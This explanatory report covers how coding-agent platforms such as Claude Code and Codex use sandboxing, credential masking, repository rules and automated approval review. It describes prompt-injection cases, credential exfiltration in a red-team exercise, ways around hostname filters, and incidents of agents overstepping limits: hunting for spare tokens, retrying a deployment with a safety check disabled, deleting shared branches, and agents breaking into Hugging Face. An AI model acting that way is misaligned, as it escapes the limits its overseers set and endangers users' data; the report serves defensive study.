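# Safety controls built into agent development platforms: sandboxing, credential masking and restricted version-control policies

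## What a coding agent can reach, and what the three controls are for

A coding agent is a language model that carries out programming tasks by calling tools, such as a command-line shell or a file editor, in a loop. The best known include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot. Software developers use them to fix bugs, write tests and prepare changes to shared code. To do this work, an agent has to run commands, use passwords and keys, and alter code that other people depend on. The platforms that run agents limit these powers in three main ways. Sandboxing enforces limits on which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. Credential masking shows the agent a placeholder instead of a real credential (a password, key or token that a service accepts as proof of permission). Repository restrictions limit what the agent may change in a repository, which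 holds a project's code and its history.

The model itself never runs anything. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that the model in OpenAI's Codex outputs either a final answer or a request for a tool call. After a request, the agent runtime, meaning the software around the model, runs the tool, adds the output to the text so far and queries the model again. OpenAI's *Local shell*, a guide for developers who build their own agents, describes the same division of work, in which OpenAI's servers return only the command and the developer's own runtime executes it. The three controls work in the runtime or outside it, in the operating system, the network or the service that hosts the code, and they do not depend on the model's good behavior.

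### One task, from request to pull request

Suppose a developer on a laptop with no sandbox asks an agent to fix the failing tests in a project's login code. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* traces a task like this through four turns. The model first requests a run of the test suite, and three tests fail. It then reads the login file and the test file. In the third turn, it edits the login file and reruns the tests, and all three pass. In the last turn, it sends the user a short message.

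The first of these steps already gives the agent access to far more than the task needs. A test suite is a program that the shell starts with the developer's own rights, so it can open any file the developer can. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the agent's access in the same way: "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists the credentials commonly within reach on such a machine: keys in environment variables (named values that a program passes on to the programs it starts), cloud passwords in a settings folder, tokens in the project's configuration files, and the SSH keys that log the developer in to other computers. The test run can also contact any network address that the laptop can, including a company's internal services.

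Reading the two files is safer for the laptop, but whatever the agent reads enters the model context, which is all the text the model can read at a given moment. Codex sends that text to the model provider's servers with each new query, including any password in a source file or test log the agent has read. Comments, error messages and project notes written by strangers also enter the context, alongside the developer's request.

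The agent needs to write to only one file to make the edit, but the developer's account can write to thousands, including the shell's start-up file, the version-control program's settings and the agent's own configuration. NVIDIA singles these out because other programs later run them or follow the settings in them, when any limits on the original command may no longer apply. If the fix needs a newer library, the agent also contacts a package registry, a public server from which developers download shared code. The downloaded code runs with the same rights as everything else.

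To share the fix with the rest of the team, the agent records it on a branch, a separate line of changes that leaves the main code as it was, and uploads the branch to a hosting service such as GitHub. There it opens a pull request, which proposes the changes for review before they join the main code. Uploading the branch and opening the pull request both use the developer's credential for the hosting service. A credential's scope is what it permits. A broad scope may cover every repository the developer works on and allow the agent to delete branches or write directly to the main code, neither of which is needed to fix a failing test.

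Opening the pull request usually starts a CI pipeline, a series of automated jobs that build, test or publish code when a repository changes. These jobs run on other machines and often hold credentials that the laptop never had. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) uses the term "privilege amplification" for this problem, in which an agent inside a tightly restricted container can still trigger a job that has production passwords and permission to deploy software. The agent's reach at the end of the task therefore depends on what anyone who can start the pipeline can make it do.

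### Why the agent has the user's rights

The agent gets most of this access without anyone deciding to grant it. An operating system normally bases a program's access on the user it runs as, with little regard to which program it is. Security researchers call this ambient authority, meaning rights that a program holds because of where it runs, whether or not it needs them. This was tolerable for most of computing's history. A text editor could read the developer's SSH keys, but its code contains no instruction to do so, and anyone who trusts the editor's maker has little reason to worry that it will.

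A coding agent's commands do not exist until the model writes them, and what it writes depends on text it has just read. The main concern is therefore the gap between what the program is allowed to do and what it will do, which was small and fairly predictable in earlier software. Goel tested this on a small scale with a five-tool agent built on GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. Each of four scenarios ran ten times without safeguards. In one, the agent used the shell in four of ten runs for work that needed only the file tools. In another, it followed instructions planted in a repository file in nine of ten runs. Every run ended badly in the other two scenarios, one with secrets in environment variables and one with a pipeline script that sent secrets out. We can't infer much about how often this happens in ordinary work from forty runs of one model in a set-up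 designed to bring the problem out. But the runs show that it can happen without a software flaw, since every tool did what its maker intended.

One remedy is to ask the user to approve each command, but users accept 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Auto mode, the default in recent versions of Claude Code, hands most of these decisions to a second model that blocks actions it classifies as risky. In figures Anthropic published with the feature, the second model let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in the company's own work. This is better than no check, but Anthropic does not recommend it as a replacement for careful human review on high-stakes systems.

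*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as an operating system treats an untrusted user. The runtime acts as the kernel, the core of the system, which handles every program's requests for files and network access and can refuse them. Two old rules follow from this: each part should have only the rights its job needs, and the part that checks requests should be separate from the part that handles outside text. Pirch and colleagues examined four general-purpose assistants rather than coding agents, which they regard as more tightly controlled. All four broke the second rule by enforcing file-access limits at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming text.

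### Four threats

The best-known danger is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this is so hard to prevent. In SQL injection, an older attack, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can stop that completely by sending the command and the data to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text before it, whoever wrote that text. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that an outsider can trick into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. He thinks the flaw may never go away, and advises designers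 to assume that an attacker could do anything the model's tools allow.

A coding agent can encounter the planted text almost anywhere. NVIDIA names repositories, pull requests, the history of changes, the instruction files that agents read at the start of a session, and replies from MCP servers, programs that give agents extra tools through the Model Context Protocol. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, July 2026) reported that hidden text on Microsoft's development platform could steer agents to sensitive data through the developer's own permissions.

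Malicious packages are a separate threat because they can do harm without misleading the model. A package is code that someone else publishes for reuse, and it runs with the permissions of whoever runs it. Human developers face this risk too, but an agent may choose and install a package without anyone looking at its name. Add-ons for the agents themselves carry the same risk. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports a flaw in four products (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI) that let the owner of a plugin's repository swap in malicious code without any action by the user, even if the user had fixed the plugin to a particular version. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) concludes that developers should treat the agent itself as untrusted code that an adversary can steer. Although the agent mostly does what it should, this is a sound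 assumption for deciding what it may access.

An agent can also do damage by mistake, without any attacker. Anthropic describes the typical case as a misjudged "blast radius", in which the agent mistakes a shared resource for a test copy, or someone else's branch for its own. In one example from the company's incident log, a user asked an agent to cancel a job. The agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. For a team that loses its production database, an accident is as harmful as an attack. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, counts accidental damage as one of two problems that need solving but worries more about injection, which makes sense because an attacker will deliberately pick the most valuable target within reach.

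The fourth threat is an agent that understands the task but exceeds its permissions to finish it. Anthropic's log has several cases. One agent met a login error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. Another retried a deployment with a safety check turned off after the check had stopped it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, cites a measurement of harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompting, and found that none of the surveyed papers on access control dealt with the problem. In a far more serious case, OpenAI agents worked together over several days to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*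 (August 2026).

Anthropic's list of causes also includes a model that pursues a goal of its own, which the company said it did not currently see in practice. The motive hardly matters for controls that sit outside the model. Rashidi makes the general point that an attacker who has fully taken over the model gains nothing if the layer that executes its commands blocks the action, and that even a well-meaning model can do damage if that layer allows everything.

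### Three controls

Sandboxing is the broadest of the three controls and applies to all four threats. It limits what can happen after an agent is misled by planted text or installs a bad package, though it prevents neither. NVIDIA's security team considers three limits mandatory: no network connections except to known destinations, no writing outside the project's folder, and no changes to the agent's configuration files, even inside that folder. The team wants the operating system to enforce the file limits, because a runtime that inspects commands can no longer track them once one program starts another. Lists of forbidden commands are unreliable for much the same reason. Rashidi cites a test of 1,709 such lists from GitHub in which between 69.0% and 98.6% proved fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. A sandbox also restricts only what runs inside it. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox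 covers the product's own shell tool, while tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. Sandboxing also doesn't prevent an agent from making mistakes inside the project's folder.

Sandboxes differ in what separates the program from the rest of the machine. One enforced by the operating system, such as Seatbelt on macOS or Bubblewrap on Linux, runs the program on the ordinary system under extra rules that also apply to every process it starts. A container gives the program its own set of files and its own view of the network and of other processes. Both rely on the host machine's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let a program out. A virtual machine runs a second kernel on simulated hardware, so an intruder who takes over that kernel still has to break through to the host. gVisor is a middle option that runs a separate kernel, as an ordinary program, between the contained code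 and the host's kernel. NVIDIA recommends full virtualization and notes that the slowdown is often modest compared with the time spent waiting for the model. Rashidi describes a flaw, since patched, in a widely used program for running containers that let a specially made container reach the host's files, and cites a benchmark in which capable models found and exploited known kinds of container weakness.

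Credential masking protects against theft and leaks. A sandbox alone handles these poorly, because an agent that needs a service must be able to reach it and prove it has permission. In a common design, the agent holds only a placeholder. A proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes on network requests and can check or alter them, inserts the real credential when a request goes to an approved address. Planted instructions or a malicious package can then steal only the placeholder, and an agent that looks for spare tokens finds nothing it can use elsewhere. Masking does much less to prevent mistakes. If the agent asks a service at an approved address to delete the wrong database, the proxy will supply the real key and the service will delete it. The damage depends on the credential's scope, which is why NVIDIA combines masking with credentials limited to what the current task needs,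 ideally short-lived tokens.

Repository restrictions protect the shared code, which is outside any sandbox on the laptop. A platform may let the agent push only to its own branch, forbid it to merge its own pull request, or hold the CI pipeline until a person approves the run. These rules mainly guard against the agent making mistakes or doing more than it was asked. In one incident in Anthropic's log, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches on the shared server, which a rule confining it to its own branch would have prevented. The rules also give a reviewer a chance to catch code introduced by an injected instruction or a bad package, if the reviewer reads it closely. The pipeline is the weak point because it often runs a proposed change before anyone has looked at it. In GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, all the steps of a job can reach the same files, credentials and network,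 so a test job can expose a password before any rule about merging applies.

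## Claude Code's local sandbox: limits on shell commands on a developer's machine

When Anthropic launched Claude Code, the main check on the agent was its user. The agent could read files freely but had to ask before changing one or running almost any command. *Beyond permission prompts*, the October 2025 post in which Anthropic introduced the sandbox, gives the reason for adding it as approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" all day stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that the problem appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch. A sandbox lets Claude Code ask less often, because a command that can't reach anything important doesn't need a person to check it first.

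### Approval fatigue and the 84% figure

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone proves little, since most commands are harmless, though the same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans. In a stronger test described in the same post, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Once per session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers had no code of their own at stake, so developers may be more careful on their own machines, but that wouldn't explain why testers refused less often after seeing more prompts.

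In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%. Much of that drop follows from the design, because in auto-allow mode Claude Code runs most sandboxed commands without asking, however effective the sandbox is. In regular permissions mode, the same limits apply but the prompts remain. The figure doesn't measure how many attacks or mistakes the sandbox stopped, and neither post that cites it gives the number of developers, the period or the kinds of prompts that remained. People may read the remaining prompts more carefully, which would improve safety, but nobody has published a measurement of that.

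### What a sandboxed command can reach

The sandbox applies to the shell commands the agent runs and to every process they start. On macOS, Claude Code uses Seatbelt, which comes with the system. On Linux, it uses bubblewrap, which the user has to install along with socat, a program that relays network traffic. On Windows, commands run without a sandbox unless the user runs Claude Code inside WSL2, Microsoft's Linux environment. Anthropic points out that the operating system enforces the sandbox's limits on the running process, whereas Claude Code's permission rules check only a command's text before it starts.

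By default, a sandboxed command can read almost everything on the computer but can write only to the folder where the developer started the session, a temporary folder and any folders the developer has added. Anthropic presumably left reading open because build tools need libraries and settings from all over the system, but this also lets commands read passwords and keys.

Sandboxed commands can't write to certain files and folders, even inside the project's folder. These include Claude Code's settings, its hooks (commands it runs automatically at set points in a session), its list of MCP servers, the shell's start-up files, the settings folders of common code editors and the parts of git's own folder that can make git run other programs. A command that could edit these files could grant itself new permissions, or add a hook or server that Claude Code would later start outside the sandbox.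 These limits apply even if the developer has marked the surrounding folder as writable. On Linux, the sandbox also covers protected files that don't exist yet by putting an empty read-only file in place of each one while the command runs.

A sandboxed command has no direct route to the network. On Linux, it runs in a separate network namespace, a private copy of the system's networking with no outside connection. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks all connections except the one to Claude Code's proxy. The proxy runs on the same machine but outside the sandbox, and Claude Code sets environment variables that configure programs to send their traffic through it. For each connection, the proxy checks the hostname against a list of denied domains and a list of allowed domains, which starts empty.

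Once a hostname passes, the proxy looks up its IP address and refuses the connection if the name resolves only to the developer's own machine or to certain other local addresses. This prevents shell commands from using an approved name to reach services that listen only on that machine. Versions before 2.1.284 lacked this check and connected to whatever address the name resolved to.

Programs that ignore the proxy variables, including most database drivers and plain SSH, can't connect even to an approved host. This is a safe way to fail, but it pushes developers to run such programs outside the sandbox.

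### Why file limits and network limits need each other

If a sandbox limited only files, a misled agent could still read an SSH key and send it anywhere. If it limited only the network, the agent could write to a file, such as the shell's start-up file, that another program later runs with full rights and an open connection. Claude Code's `filesystem.disabled` setting turns off the file limits but keeps the network limits. Anthropic warns that a command could then rewrite Claude Code's own settings and widen its access on the next run, and recommends turning off the file limits only for trusted work.

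Reading is open by default, so protecting credentials depends heavily on the network limits. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine instructions but also asked the agent to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that checks on the model could not help, because the request came from the user, and that only limits on the environment would work. It named network controls that block the transfer whatever the intent, and file limits that keep the credentials out of reach. The sandbox's default settings supply only the network controls, which may ask the user to approve a new address. The user in this exercise already trusted the instructions and might have approved it.

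### One package install

Suppose a developer has turned on the sandbox in auto-allow mode and approved the address of npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. The agent requests a command to install a new library. Claude Code finds no rule against the command and runs it inside the sandbox without a prompt. The package manager reads the project's list of dependencies and requests a connection to the registry through the proxy. The hostname is on the allowed list, so the proxy opens the connection, and the package manager unpacks the download in the project's folder. If the package manager also keeps a cache elsewhere in the developer's home folder, the developer has to add the cache folder to the `allowWrite` list.

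Many packages include a script that runs during installation. Such a script may try to contact a host that the developer has never approved, either to download a missing component or to send out data it found on the disk. The proxy checks only the hostname, so it can't distinguish between these cases. But the script inherits the install command's sandbox, so it can reach the network only through the proxy.

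The next step depends on the permission mode. In manual mode, the command waits while Claude Code asks the developer. A plain "yes" allows the host for the rest of the session, and "don't ask again" allows it in later sessions too. In auto mode, where a second model reviews the agent's actions, the agent must list the hosts a command needs before the command starts. The proxy refuses any host that isn't on the list. If the reviewing model agrees, the agent can then run the command again with the host added, and the permission ends when the command does. In the mode that bypasses permission prompts, the connection normally goes through unchecked. A developer can turn on `strictAllowlist` to have the connection refused outright in every mode.

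If the installation fails because of the refusal, Claude Code tells the agent which host the proxy blocked, and the agent may ask to retry the whole command outside the sandbox. In manual mode, the developer sees a prompt with the word "unsandboxed" in its title. Approving the retry gives the script access to every file and address the developer can reach, rather than just the one blocked host. The prompt looks much like the earlier one for approving the host, so a tired user could easily miss the difference.

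If the developer has written an allow rule to avoid being asked about the install command, the same rule approves the unsandboxed retry without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one allow rule for shell commands by June 2026, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules.

Anthropic recognizes that a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and that a persuasive injected prompt or a careless click can lead that process to make an exception. Approval fatigue, which led Anthropic to build the sandbox, can therefore also cause users to let commands run outside it.

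### What runs outside the boundary

Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files and fetching web pages follow its permission rules instead of the sandbox. If a developer hides a folder with the sandbox's `denyRead` setting, shell commands can't open it but the file-reading tool still can. A permission rule against reading the folder is the better choice, because Claude Code applies it to the tool and also adds it to the sandbox's list. The sandbox's list of allowed domains likewise doesn't limit the web-fetching tool.

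MCP servers on the developer's machine and hooks also run with the developer's full rights. Hooks need particular care because they can come with someone else's repository. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to trust a folder. In the most direct case, the code was a hook in a downloaded repository's settings file, and the sandbox would not have contained it. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent before it reads or runs a project's configuration.

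Developers can exempt commands from the sandbox by adding them to a list called `excludedCommands`. Docker, the most common program for running containers, doesn't work inside the sandbox, so many projects will need at least one entry. An entry is risky if it covers a program that takes its instructions from a file in the project, because the agent can write that file and then run its instructions with the developer's full rights. When the agent chains several commands together, Claude Code exempts them only if every one matches the list, and it keeps some kinds of command line sandboxed regardless. Excluded commands still go through the normal permission checks. Even so, Anthropic describes exclusion as "a convenience, not a security boundary".

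This upkeep is a major drawback of the sandbox. Anthropic called sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" when it introduced auto mode, since each new capability needs its own configuration. Each exception a developer makes to keep work moving also reduces what the sandbox restricts.

For these reasons, Anthropic doesn't consider the shell sandbox sufficient for unsupervised runs. It recommends running all of Claude Code inside a boundary, so that the file tools, MCP servers and hooks are inside too. The boundary can be a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime, the open-source package on which Anthropic built the shell sandbox.

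### The defaults, and the settings that change them

Anthropic's documentation from late 2026 describes a sandbox whose defaults favor uninterrupted work. The developer has to turn the sandbox on, and several of the default settings leave a way around it.

| Default in late 2026 | Setting that closes the gap |
|---|---|
| The sandbox is off | `sandbox.enabled` set to `true` |
| If the sandbox can't start, commands run without it | `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` set to `true` |
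| The agent may retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, with approval | `sandbox.allowUnsandboxedCommands` set to `false` |
| Commands can read credential files and credentials in environment variables | A `deny` entry in `sandbox.credentials` for each file and variable |
| A user or a reviewing model can approve a new host | `strictAllowlist` set to `true` |

Claude Code can easily fall back to running commands without the sandbox. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing* documentation (May 2026 version), the default security policy in versions 24.04 and later of Ubuntu, a widely used Linux distribution, blocks a feature that bubblewrap needs. Until the user changes that policy, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed. A developer who turned the sandbox on and overlooked the warning might believe it was working. If `failIfUnavailable` is set, Claude Code does not start without a working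 sandbox, and if the sandbox breaks later in the session, Claude Code blocks the commands that should have run inside it.

Credentials take more work to protect because Claude Code has no built-in list of files to hide. The developer has to name each file, and it's easy to forget a token that some program saved years ago. A broader setting, `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`, blocks reads from the home folder and other places where users keep files, with a few exceptions. Claude Code can also mask credentials that sandboxed commands need to use.

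If a command prints a password, the sandbox also can't stop that password from reaching the model's provider, because Claude Code's own connection to the provider doesn't pass through the sandbox.

### Settings that an administrator enforces

A company can require the sandbox through managed settings, which it sends to every developer's machine and which override the developer's own settings. Anthropic's example configuration turns the sandbox on, prevents Claude Code from starting without it and stops Claude Code from retrying commands outside it. The shell sandbox is the only isolation that Claude Code can enforce by itself. A company that prefers containers or virtual machines has to use other tools to stop its developers from running Claude Code outside them.

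Once an administrator has disabled the retry this way, Claude Code also ignores any excluded commands and writable folders that a project's own settings file adds. Otherwise, a downloaded repository can use those settings to loosen the sandbox of the person who opens it. This protection works fully only from version 2.1.285. In earlier versions, a project could turn the retry back on for a developer who had disabled it in their personal settings.

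Administrators have less control over developers. Claude Code combines lists from different settings files, so a developer can add entries to a company's list unless a separate lock prevents it. Anthropic offers locks for network domains (`allowManagedDomainsOnly`) and for exceptions to blocked reading (`allowManagedReadPathsOnly`), but not for excluded commands or writable folders. Commands that developers type at Claude Code's prompt also usually run outside the sandbox, which matters less because they could run the same commands in any other terminal. But an exclusion that a developer adds for convenience also applies when the agent runs the excluded command, even if planted text has misled the agent.

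### The limits of filtering by hostname

The proxy allows or blocks each connection based on the hostname the program gives it. It doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it can't see what the program sends or check that the encrypted request is for the named host. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to use this to reach hosts that aren't on the allowlist. A company can substitute its own proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic. Claude Code's allowlist doesn't apply to traffic that passes through that proxy, so the proxy has to do all the filtering.

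Broad domains are a more ordinary problem because a program can leak data through them without disguising its traffic. Anthropic's example is github.com, which developers have good reason to approve. Anyone can open an account there, so a program that can upload to the site can send data to a stranger's account.

The same thing happened with Anthropic's own address in Claude Cowork, its desktop product for general office work. An outside party reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could lead Claude to upload other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the product can't work without contacting Anthropic. Anthropic fixed this with a second proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token. It now recommends treating each allowed domain as a "capability grant", meaning permission to use every function the domain offers. This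 is harder than judging whether a site is reputable, and few developers are likely to do it when a prompt interrupts their work.

The filter has also had a bug. GitLab's security advisory *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a flaw in the runtime package that left network limits unenforced when a policy listed no allowed domains, which should be the strictest setting. Anthropic has released a fix. The bug fits the company's wider experience that established tools such as hypervisors and system-call filters held up, while the parts it built around them failed.

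Some optional settings weaken the sandbox to improve compatibility. On Linux, one lets the sandbox run inside an ordinary Docker container but exposes information about other processes. Another lets programs such as the Chromium browser use their own sandboxes, but Anthropic warns that code may then escape Claude Code's sandbox. On macOS, a developer can let sandboxed commands open other applications, which run outside the sandbox. Allowing access to Docker's control socket, which programs use to send Docker instructions, effectively gives sandboxed commands access to the whole machine.

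### From "fully isolated" to "not a complete isolation boundary"

In October 2025, Anthropic wrote that with sandboxing, even a successful prompt injection is "fully isolated", and that a compromised agent could not steal the user's SSH keys. By late 2026, it said the sandbox reduces risk but is "not a complete isolation boundary".

In its original documentation from autumn 2025, Anthropic warned about broad domains and ways around the hostname filter, which are among the sandbox's main limits. On the same page, it claimed that the sandbox "ensures your system remains secure" after a successful injection, and that sentence was still there in May 2026. Someone who read only the launch post would have trusted the sandbox too much, and the later wording is accurate.

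How well the sandbox protects SSH keys depends on its configuration. Under the default settings, a sandboxed command can read the keys. They stay on the machine only if the network filter works, no approved host accepts uploads from strangers and nobody lets the command run outside the sandbox. A developer can make the keys much safer by blocking both shell commands and file tools from accessing the key folder, and by turning off the option to retry commands outside the sandbox.

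## OpenAI Codex: removing secrets and network access before the agent starts

The cloud version of OpenAI's Codex removes credentials before the agent starts, which avoids much of the problem that Claude Code's local sandbox has in protecting keys within the agent's reach. It runs each task in a container on OpenAI's servers, away from the developer's own files, and divides the task into a setup phase and an agent phase. The version that runs on a developer's machine also cuts off the network by default, but it leaves credentials in place and relies on a sandbox and approval prompts.

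### The two phases of a cloud task

According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, Codex first creates a container with a copy of the repository and runs a setup script, which installs the packages and tools the project needs. The user writes this script in advance, or lets Codex install the dependencies itself if the project uses a common package manager. The script has full internet access and can use any secrets the user has stored for the project. Codex then removes the secrets and starts the agent, which by default has no internet access. The agent edits files, runs tests and shows the user its changes. The user then decides whether to open a pull request.

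Codex removes secrets and network access before the agent starts, so both are gone by the time it reads text that a stranger may have written. Instructions planted in that text can still mislead the agent, but it has no stored password to give away and no connection to send one over. The same limits apply if the agent makes a mistake or looks for spare credentials. They don't depend on a person or a second model judging the agent's requests correctly.

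The protection covers only what the user has marked as a secret. Codex keeps ordinary environment variables for the whole task, so the agent can read a password that someone has stored as a variable.

### A project that needs a private package

Suppose a company's web application depends on a billing package in a repository that only employees can read. The user stores an access token as a secret, and the setup script uses it to download the package. Once the agent starts, it can read the billing code, run the application's tests against it and change how the application calls it. The agent can't download a newer version of the package, because it has neither the token nor network access. If the task requires a newer version, a script has to download it before the agent runs again.

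With internet access turned on, the agent could install public packages but still not the private one. It also can't publish a new release of the billing package, run a test that logs in to a live payment service, or deploy the application. A user could allow these tasks by storing the token as an ordinary variable, but that would remove the protection. For agents that developers build themselves, OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends keeping the credential in a proxy outside the agent's environment.

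A setup script can also leave a copy of the secret behind. In *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection*, a thread on OpenAI's forum from the product's research preview, a user with private dependencies describes a setup script that saves a GitHub token in git's global configuration file, in the home folder. Unless the script deletes the entry, the token may still be there when the agent starts, because OpenAI promises to remove secrets from the environment but doesn't mention searching the disk for copies.

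Caching can make a token left on disk last longer. Codex saves the container after setup and reuses it for up to 12 hours. For business customers, everyone with access to the environment shares the saved container, so the token could end up in a colleague's task. Codex discards the saved container if someone changes the secrets, variables or scripts.

The bigger weakness is setup, when a package's install script can access both the secrets and an open network connection. A malicious package could steal the token before the agent starts. Claude Code's sandbox is stricter here because an install script inside it can reach only approved hosts. But a malicious package in Codex cloud can read only the secrets stored for one project, whereas on a laptop it might read every key the developer owns. A token that can only read the billing package would limit the loss further.

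Later tasks can also install new packages. When Codex reuses a saved container, it switches to the task's branch and then runs an optional maintenance script to update the dependencies. An agent may have added a package to the dependency list in an earlier task, so reviewers should check changes to that list with particular care.

### Internet access for the cloud agent

Users can turn on internet access for the agent phase separately for each environment. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists three starting points: an empty allowlist, a preset list of about 70 domains that developers commonly need, and the whole internet. The preset list includes github.com, gitlab.com and google.com, so it has the same weakness as allowing a broad domain in Claude Code.

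The user can also restrict the agent to web requests normally used to fetch data, which blocks ordinary uploads. This makes leaks harder but doesn't rule them out, because the agent can still put information in the address of a page it requests.

OpenAI illustrates the danger with an example in which a user asks an agent to fix a GitHub issue. Someone has planted a command in the issue's text, and when the agent runs it, the command sends part of the repository's history to an outsider. Removing the secrets would not have prevented this. In the billing example, the company's private code is still in the container, and a misled agent with internet access could send it out.

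### Sandbox mode and approval policy

On a developer's machine, Codex has a sandbox mode, which determines what a command can do, and a separate approval policy, which determines when Codex must stop and request approval. OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists three common modes. In `read-only`, the agent can inspect files but needs approval to change them or run commands. In `workspace-write`, it can also edit files and run commands within the project's folder and temporary folders, without network access. `danger-full-access` removes the limits. There are also three common approval policies. Under `untrusted`, Codex requests approval before running any command outside a trusted set. Under `on-request`, it does so when it needs to leave the sandbox, and under `never`, it doesn't request approval.

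| Sandbox mode | Approval policy | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| `workspace-write` | `on-request` | The agent works freely in the project and asks before writing elsewhere or using the network |
| `workspace-write` | `untrusted` | The agent edits freely but asks before running commands outside the trusted set |
| `read-only` | `on-request` | The agent reads files and asks before doing anything else |
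| `read-only` | `never` | The agent can only read, which suits automated jobs |
| `danger-full-access` | `never` | The agent has no sandbox and never asks |

Codex recommends the combination in the first row as the default for folders under version control. For other folders it recommends `read-only`, presumably because the developer would have no earlier version to restore. Under the `never` policy, a sandboxed agent can still do only what the sandbox allows, but the policy becomes dangerous when combined with full access.

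Codex uses the same operating-system tools as Claude Code on macOS and Linux, and now has its own sandbox for Windows. Wiesen, an OpenAI engineer, recalls that before the Windows sandbox existed, users had to choose between approving nearly every command, even those that only read a file, and turning off all restrictions.

Codex's defaults are stricter than Claude Code's, with the sandbox on from the start and no network access for commands. On macOS, if the system can't enforce the chosen limits, Codex doesn't run the command, while Claude Code by default runs it without a sandbox. But Codex's usual mode restricts writing much more than reading, so the developer has to add rules to hide SSH keys and other credentials.

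Tools from MCP servers and connected apps remain outside the sandbox, but OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that Codex always requires approval for a tool call labeled as destructive. The tool's author supplies the label, so the rule offers little protection if the label is missing or false.

### Why the agent can't write to `.git`

Git keeps a project's history, branches and settings in a folder called `.git`. In `workspace-write` mode, the agent can edit the code around this folder but can't change anything inside it. In some git setups, `.git` is a file that points to a folder elsewhere, and Codex protects that folder too. It applies the same rule to `.codex` and `.agents`, which can hold settings and instructions for agents.

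The rule exists partly because git can run programs from this folder, and Claude Code protects parts of it for the same reason. Git hooks, for example, are scripts that git runs at certain moments, such as just before it saves a commit. OpenAI's *Permissions* recommends similar care with other scripts, build steps and package manager hooks, but Codex can't make all of those read-only because the agent often has to edit scripts and build steps.

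Codex's rule is broader than Claude Code's and also protects the commit history. An agent that makes a mistake can't delete a local branch or rewrite old commits without leaving the sandbox, so the developer can still go back to the last commit. Uncommitted changes aren't protected this way, and OpenAI advises starting from a clean state and committing often.

The read-only rule for `.git` makes that advice harder to follow. Git commands run by the agent inherit the sandbox's limits, so the agent can show diffs and read the history, but it must ask to leave the sandbox to commit, create a branch or merge, because these all write to `.git`. A developer who wants a commit after every small step will see many prompts. A rule that lets git commands run without asking would avoid them, but if the rule is broad, it also permits the destructive commands that the read-only folder would have blocked.

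### Automatic review of approval requests

OpenAI encountered the same approval fatigue as Anthropic. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that users who tired of approval prompts turned on full access, approved commands they didn't understand or wrote overly broad rules. A sizable minority of OpenAI's own users let any command that started with "python" run outside the sandbox, a rule that allows almost any program to run. One configuration file allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself with no sandbox and no prompts.

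Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, sends approval requests to a second Codex agent instead of the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer handles requests to run a command outside the sandbox, use a blocked network address, edit a file elsewhere on the machine, call certain external tools or visit a new website. It doesn't review actions the sandbox already permits. Prompts asking whether Codex may control other applications on the user's computer still go to the user.

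The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls with their output, and the exact action proposed, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It is instructed to block actions that would send private data to untrusted places, search for credentials, persistently weaken security, or cause serious damage that is hard to undo. It approves low-risk and medium-risk actions if the policy allows them, and refuses critical ones. It approves high-risk actions only if the user has authorized them clearly enough and no rule forbids them.

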